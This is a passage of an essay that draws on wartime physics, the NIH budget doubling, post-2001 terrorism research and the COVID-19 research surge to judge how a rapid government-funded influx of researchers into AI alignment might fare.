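The government's interest achieved little at first. Albert Einstein's letter about the possibility of atomic bombs reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and officials set up a committee on uranium. According to *Industrializing a small field*, British scientists later calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium, rather than the tons estimated earlier. They sent a report to the committee's head, who put it in his safe and told nobody. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, eventually flew to the United States and went from one American scientist to the next until they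 acted on it. By then almost two years had passed since Roosevelt received the letter.

The larger mobilisation was the work of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who in June 1940 persuaded Roosevelt to give him money and authority over military research. Bush recruited four men to help him run it:

- Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- James Conant, president of Harvard
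- Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences and chairman of Bell Labs
- Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology.

These four already knew many of the country's best physicists, and they recruited others to work on radar, the atomic bomb and other weapons. A university president could also let professors stop teaching, which an outside funder could not have done. Bush therefore redirected people who could already lead research instead of waiting for a new generation of physicists, and these people brought colleagues and students with them.

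Central coordination did not guarantee good judgement. When Oliphant arrived, the uranium committee had been part of Bush's organisation for about a year, yet its head had ignored the British report.

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but most of them built or ran factories. A similar headcount for alignment would be a poor guide to the number of researchers, especially if much of the money went on data centres.

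People usually judge the physicists by whether their weapons worked. It is easy to check whether a radar set detects approaching aircraft, and the first atomic bomb exploded in a test in July 1945. These results show that some of the work was extremely successful, but they don't show the average quality of wartime physics, because historians remember the bomb better than the projects that failed. *Industrializing a small field* also relies on other people's histories and doesn't measure research quality.

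The clear target made it much easier to manage many people. Bush's colleagues could divide the work into parts, give each part to a laboratory, and find out fairly soon whether the parts worked together. They could also rely on a good deal of existing theory, which British scientists had used to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need before anyone had built one. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a training method will work on a much more capable system, and often no clear way to test whether it has worked.

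The war also made it easier for physicists to change subject. In 1942 they had strong reasons to drop their own research, and no private company was offering them several times their salary to work on the opposite side of the problem. The case offers some support for the proposal to recruit whole research groups, but mainly where their leaders' existing skills fit the task. Alignment probably has fewer such leaders than radar did.

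### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the American government raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer prices, the increase was 76% in five years, compared with 40% in the ten years to 1997. The budget then grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and did not grow in 2006 or 2007. By 2007 its purchasing power was 6.6% lower than in 2004.

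*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined how this affected scientists. The table combines the paper's figures for first-time and experienced applicants for the NIH's main research grant, which lets a scientist run an independent laboratory.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who applied | 17,139 | 20,027 | 22,946 |
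| People who won a grant | 5,905 | 6,923 | 5,704 |
| Share of all applicants who won | 34% | 35% | 25% |
| Share of first-time applicants who won | 24% | 23% | 17% |
| Share of experienced applicants who won | 40% | 41% | 29% |

An applicant's chances of winning a grant hardly changed while the NIH's budget was doubling, because the number of applicants grew about as fast as the number of grants. Over the next three years, the number of applicants rose another 15%, while the number of winners fell 18%. Fewer people won a grant in 2006 than in 1998, even though the NIH had nearly twice as much money.

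One reason is that grants had become larger. The average new grant rose 59%, from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, while the number of new grants rose 30%. Some of the extra money covered inflation, and some presumably bought better equipment or more staff. Goolsbee's work on wages suggests that some may also have gone to paying the same kinds of people more.

Scientists responded to the worse odds by writing more proposals. Winners of new grants had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per grant in 2003, and 2.1 in 2007. In 1997 more than half of winners had succeeded with their first version, but by 2007 only 28% did. All this writing took time away from research and from reviewing the growing number of other people's proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen thought it might also make scientists choose safer topics that reviewers were likely to approve.

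#### Why a sudden increase causes trouble later

Freeman and Van Reenen explained the problem with a model that economists use for investment in factories. If K is the number of researchers in a given year, I the number of newcomers, and δ the share of researchers who leave each year, then

K(this year) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year).

Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers loses 8% of them a year, so it needs 80 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If a government wants to double the field to 2,000 within a year, the field must take in 1,080 newcomers that year, but only 160 the next year to replace those who leave. Universities that have set up courses to train 1,080 people a year will then have far more places than the field needs, and students halfway through those courses will be competing for far fewer jobs.

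| | Intake before | Highest yearly intake | Intake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double in one year | 80 | 1,080 | 160 |
| Double in five equal steps | 80 | 344 | 160 |

The slower plan still ends with a drop, but a much smaller one. It also makes growth less disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assumed that disruption rises faster than the number of new people, since opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added, adding 1,000 at once causes 1,000² = 1,000,000 units of disruption, while adding 200 a year for five years causes 5 × 200² = 200,000, a fifth as much.

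That factor of five comes from the assumption about squares, which nobody had measured for biomedical laboratories. The model also leaves out the benefit of having the researchers sooner. If a government expected dangerously capable AI within three years, a five-year plan could avoid a lot of disruption but finish too late to be useful. However, the government would then need people who could contribute within those three years, and most juniors would still be in training.

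#### Young scientists

Postdocs, who have finished a PhD but don't yet have a permanent job, do much of the work in a biomedical laboratory. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18%, and the number of full-time senior academics in the life sciences by 13%. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, which fits Romer's observation that foreigners respond faster than Americans when science expands.

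Permanent posts were already scarce before the NIH's budget doubled. There were 0.54 postdocs for each tenured academic in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s got academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen estimated that no more than 20% to 30% of those in the 2000s could expect a post in academic research. The average age at which scientists won their first main grant also rose, from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen didn't blame the doubling for this trend, but pointed out that the NIH hadn't used the extra money to reverse it.

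An alignment programme could easily make the same mistake, because funding fellowships is simpler than creating permanent jobs. The programme would have one advantage, in that postdocs it could no longer support might find work at AI companies, although some of those jobs would involve making models more capable.

#### Whether the money produced better science

Freeman and Van Reenen found little evidence that the doubling had sped up discoveries, though most scientists believed it had. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, without an obvious jump. Biology and medicine also didn't increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, even though they received a larger share of basic research funding.

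They also cited a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed one. The two groups were presumably about equally good, so a large difference in their later publications would have suggested that the money mattered. The difference was small, though larger for younger scientists. Those who missed out may have found money elsewhere, which would hide some of the grants' benefit. Most of the study period was also before the doubling.

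None of this shows that the extra money was wasted. Nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without it. Counting papers also misses any improvement in their quality, though *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported no obvious outpouring of high-quality research. Biomedical research can take more than a decade to produce a treatment, so figures that end in 2005 were bound to miss some of the benefits.

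The NIH differed from an alignment programme mainly in size and speed. It already had thousands of experienced scientists and a long-established review system, so its expansion put less strain on supervisors than 2,000 newcomers would put on those in alignment. Its budget grew by only about 14% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is slower than most estimates of the alignment field's ordinary growth. The case is much better evidence about what happens when growth stops than about what happens when a small field doubles in a year.

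### Terrorism research after September 2001

Terrorism research was closer in size to alignment research. In the 1990s, only about 400 people wrote for its two main journals, and few of them studied terrorism full time. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the American government greatly increased funding for the field, and thousands of researchers joined it.

*How Did 9/11 Affect Terrorism Research?* (Phillips, 2021) counted academic articles with "terrorism" or "terrorist" in the title. Journals published about 39 a year in the decade before 2001 and 283 a year in the decade after it. They published 168 in 2001 itself, most of them in the last few months. For about ten years, psychologists replaced political scientists as the largest group of regular authors. The number of articles stayed high, averaging 304 a year from 2002 to 2019, whereas the NIH's budget leveled off below what newcomers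 had hoped for.

Most of the people who wrote these articles wrote only one. Phillips's search returned 9,986 authors between 1970 and 2019, of whom 1,723 had written two or more articles. (The first number includes some people twice, under different versions of their names.) Similarly, most people who write safety papers for machine-learning conferences have no detected connection with specialist organisations. But some of the one-time authors must have been useful. A doctor who had treated survivors of a bombing, for instance, might have had only one important paper to write.

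#### Stagnation

Terrorism research had a poor reputation before the influx. The researcher Andrew Silke examined the field's two main journals and found that over 80% of articles from 1995 to 1999 relied entirely on secondary sources, such as newspapers and other people's books. When he repeated the exercise in the late 2000s, after six or seven years of new money and people, researchers were collaborating more and using somewhat more statistics, but most still relied on secondary sources.

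Marc Sageman was much harsher in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* (2014). He had spent eight years working with American intelligence agencies and had done academic research on how people join terrorist groups. He argued that the rush of money and newcomers had harmed the field, and that it was no closer to explaining why a person turns to political violence.

Sageman blamed the funders as well as the recipients. In his account, officials who knew little about terrorism chose the questions. They first asked why terrorists hated America, and people who knew little about the groups involved responded by writing at length about the Quran. Officials then funded research on how al-Qaeda's agents recruited vulnerable young Muslims in mosques. He wrote that after ten years of searching, nobody had found any such recruiters except undercover FBI agents. Studies of members suggested that people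 usually joined through friends and relatives.

Sageman thought that many academics took a "rather mercenary interest" in terrorism but stayed focused on their old subjects, which is close to what Wentworth fears for alignment. He also described self-appointed experts who drowned out real scholars on television. This seems likely to happen in a field as prominent as AI safety.

A large share of the money went to government laboratories and computer scientists, who tried to predict terrorists' behaviour with computer models. Sageman took part in almost a dozen of these projects and couldn't name a useful insight from them. The modellers were technically skilled but lacked good data to test their models. The government had the data but kept it classified. It also wouldn't pay researchers to assemble public information, and one official asked Sageman why he should fund that when the facts were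 already public.

Alignment researchers without access to frontier models have a milder version of this problem, because they can still run as many experiments on small open models as they can afford.

#### The replies, and a later count

Several leading scholars rejected Sageman's claim, including Jessica Stern, Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who argued that the field had made considerable progress on important questions. They had an interest in the answer, particularly McCauley and Moskalenko, because Sageman had used the same article to criticise their theory of how people become radical. Sageman also had an interest, because he listed his own theory among those that events had supported.

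In *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, Schuurman (2018) tried to settle part of the argument by examining all 3,442 items that nine terrorism journals published over ten years. Of these, 2,552 were research. The table compares his results with Silke's earlier ones.

| | Silke, two journals, 1995–99 | Schuurman, nine journals, 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Relied only on secondary sources | Over 80% | 46% |
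| Reviewed existing literature and did nothing else | 62% | 39% |
| Used interviews | 10% | 16% |
| Used databases | 7% | 8% |
| Used no statistics | 71% to 85%, depending on the year | 78% |
| Had a single author | Over 90% (whole of the 1990s) | 73% |

The field also kept improving. The share of research articles with some first-hand data rose from 48% in 2007 to 60% in 2016, and the share with any statistics rose from 17% to 28%. Schuurman concluded that terrorism research had begun to flourish rather than stagnate.

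He acknowledged that his standard for first-hand data was low, since a ten-minute telephone call counted the same as years of fieldwork. Part of the improvement comes from including new journals, especially one that often publishes people with field experience in counterterrorism. Without that journal, the share of articles with first-hand data still rose from 37% to 55%, so the trend seems real.

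Schuurman was more worried about one-time authors. He found that 75% of authors wrote only one research article in the ten years, and called this a slight improvement on Silke's figure of 83%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Silke's was a share of papers rather than of people. Even if most people in a field write only once, repeat authors can still write most of its papers. If each author of each article is counted as one contribution, one-time authors made at most half of the contributions in Schuurman's data. The improvement may therefore have been larger than he thought, although people were also more likely to appear twice in Schuurman's nine journals than in Silke's two.

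Sageman and Schuurman could both be right, because they measured different things. Schuurman showed that more researchers were collecting evidence, but he didn't test whether they had explained why people turn to violence. He thought the field was still far from confirming any of the many explanations. Silke and Schmidt-Petersen (2017), in *The Golden Age?*, likewise reported that worries about quality had persisted through what they called a "massive influx" of researchers and funding.

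The influx seems to have increased the amount of decent terrorism research, but only after several years and a great deal of poor work. There was no control group, so better software, new journals or a younger generation might have improved the field's methods anyway. If alignment followed a similar path, an influx would probably be judged a failure after three years but might not be after fifteen. The later improvement would do little for a programme intended to influence how companies build AI in the next few years.

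### The COVID-19 research surge

No field of COVID-19 research existed before 2020, although virologists had studied related viruses for decades. By August 2021, 720,801 authors had published about 210,000 papers on the disease, according to *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021). In 2020, 245,222 established scientists published on it for the first time. HIV and AIDS had never attracted more than 17,968 such newcomers in a year.

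Governments and other funders committed about $14 billion directly to COVID-19 research, and far more to vaccines and treatments. But money can't explain the whole surge in papers. Many scientists could write about COVID-19 without a new grant, and some had little else to do while their laboratories were closed.

Ioannidis and colleagues divided science into 174 subfields and found that researchers from every one, including fisheries and architecture, had published on COVID-19. About 28% of these researchers published their COVID-19 work mainly outside the three subfields where they had previously published most. One expert on solar cells wrote about how the disease spread among hospital staff.

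About 19% of the most influential active scientists published on COVID-19, compared with 9% of established scientists in general, so the people who took up the subject weren't mainly weak researchers looking for an easy one. If much of the work was poor, that was probably partly because able people were working quickly on a subject they didn't know well. A government that recruited excellent physicists or economists into alignment could have the same problem at first.

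#### Comparing quality

*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 539 of the COVID-19 clinical papers published by 14 May 2020 with papers on other subjects, matched by study type and published in the same journals a year earlier. It scored both groups with standard checklists, which cover, for example, whether the researchers chose their patients fairly and followed them for long enough.

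| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe a group of patients (out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without a condition (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Journals accepted the typical COVID-19 paper after 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers. Among the COVID-19 papers, case series and cohort studies that were accepted faster also scored lower, which suggests that hurried reviewing was part of the problem. But journals might also have hurried papers on urgent subjects for which good data weren't yet available.

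Some of the difference was unavoidable, because nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020. Follow-up was long enough in only 57% of the COVID-19 case series, compared with 97% of the earlier ones, and this accounts for about 40% of the gap in their scores. For cohort studies, follow-up length accounts for about 30% of the gap. The rest is harder to excuse. For example, among studies other than case series, only 1.5% of those on COVID-19 had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 11.5% of the earlier ones.

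Jung and colleagues also compared studies of diagnostic tests and randomised trials, but these results are of little use because their counts of reliable diagnostic studies are inconsistent and they had only three matched pairs of trials.

Two other studies compared COVID-19 papers with other papers from the same months, so changes over time can't explain the differences they found. *Following the science?* examined four leading medical journals and rated 33% of their COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of their other papers. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found that COVID-19 research was weaker than other work in the same highly ranked journals. Even editors who had many papers to choose from published weaker work on the new subject, perhaps because readers needed answers immediately.

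Clinical trials may be an exception. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* compared trials from the pandemic with earlier ones, and found that the design of the pandemic trials may have been no worse than usual and was better in some respects. It criticised Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between studies, such as how early the research was. The criticism is fair, but doctors who had to rely on the early papers still had weaker evidence, whatever the reason.

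*Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* estimates that about 2 million scientists had published on COVID-19 within four years, and judges most of the peer-reviewed work to be of low quality. The influx also made this work harder to check. Ioannidis and colleagues warned that flawed papers could pass peer review because the reviewers came from the same population as the authors. An enlarged alignment field would have the same weakness if most of its reviewers were newcomers.

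#### One question, two ways of answering it

Weak early studies led many people to hope that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, would treat COVID-19. Jung and colleagues report that a public register listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving the drug by 30 June 2020. Later trials found no benefit. The poor early research wasted the time of the people who did it, and it also drew other scientists and their patients into work when their effort could have gone towards something more promising.

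Britain's RECOVERY trial answered the same question much better. Doctors in hospitals across the country followed one simple plan, randomly assigning thousands of patients to one of several treatments or to ordinary care. By June 2020, about three months after it began, the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. Experts in running trials designed it, and most of the doctors who took part didn't need that expertise.

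This trial is perhaps the most encouraging example for an influx, because a few experienced people directed many others without training each of them to lead research. An alignment version might have 500 newcomers test the same few training methods on many models, with one team choosing the methods and analysing all the results. That would need far less senior time than 500 separate projects. But AI agents could already do much of this testing. Alignment researchers would also first have to agree on what to measure, whereas the trial's organisers could count deaths.

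The vaccines were an even larger success, and they also came mainly from people with relevant experience. Their developers built on many years of earlier work, and large trials could show within months whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. The pandemic lowered the average quality of research and produced a literature that was very hard to search, but it also produced a large amount of valuable work.

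### Comparing the four cases

Four conditions seem to have mattered. The table also includes a hypothetical influx into alignment.

| Case | Existing senior researchers | Clear test of success | Central coordination | Lasting funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime physics | Many, including heads of laboratories | Yes, the weapon worked or it didn't | Strong, after a slow start | Through the war, and much of it afterwards |
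| NIH doubling | Many | Partly, but some results took decades | Weak, since scientists mostly chose their own topics | No, growth stopped after five years |
| Terrorism research | Few | No | Weak | Fairly lasting, though money later declined |
| COVID-19 research | Many in medicine and virology, few among entrants from distant fields | Yes for vaccines and treatments, less so elsewhere | Strong in a few large trials, weak elsewhere | Mostly emergency money |
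| Alignment influx | Few | Only for some problems | Up to the government | Up to the government |

Wartime physics had all four conditions and terrorism research had at most one, which fits their results. The NIH had plenty of experienced scientists, so its main problem was a budget that rose quickly and then stopped growing. In all three peacetime cases, large numbers of people could enter the field before anyone knew whether there would be enough good work, supervision or jobs for them.

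Comparing hydroxychloroquine trials is more informative than comparing whole fields, because the disease, the drug and the test of success were the same. The RECOVERY trial established whether the drug worked, while many smaller trials duplicated one another. But RECOVERY also had excellent leaders and worked within a national health service, so coordination may not fully explain its success.

Four chosen cases cannot establish a general rule. They are well known partly because their results were dramatic, and a different selection could have pointed to different conditions. With four cases and four conditions, a pattern that fits is easy to find. The researchers also measured success differently each time, using working weapons for physics, grants and publications for the NIH, research methods for terrorism studies, and checklists for COVID-19 research. A fairer test would apply the same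 measures to every field that governments have expanded quickly. Freeman and Van Reenen mention several others, including cancer research, nanotechnology, and American science after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.
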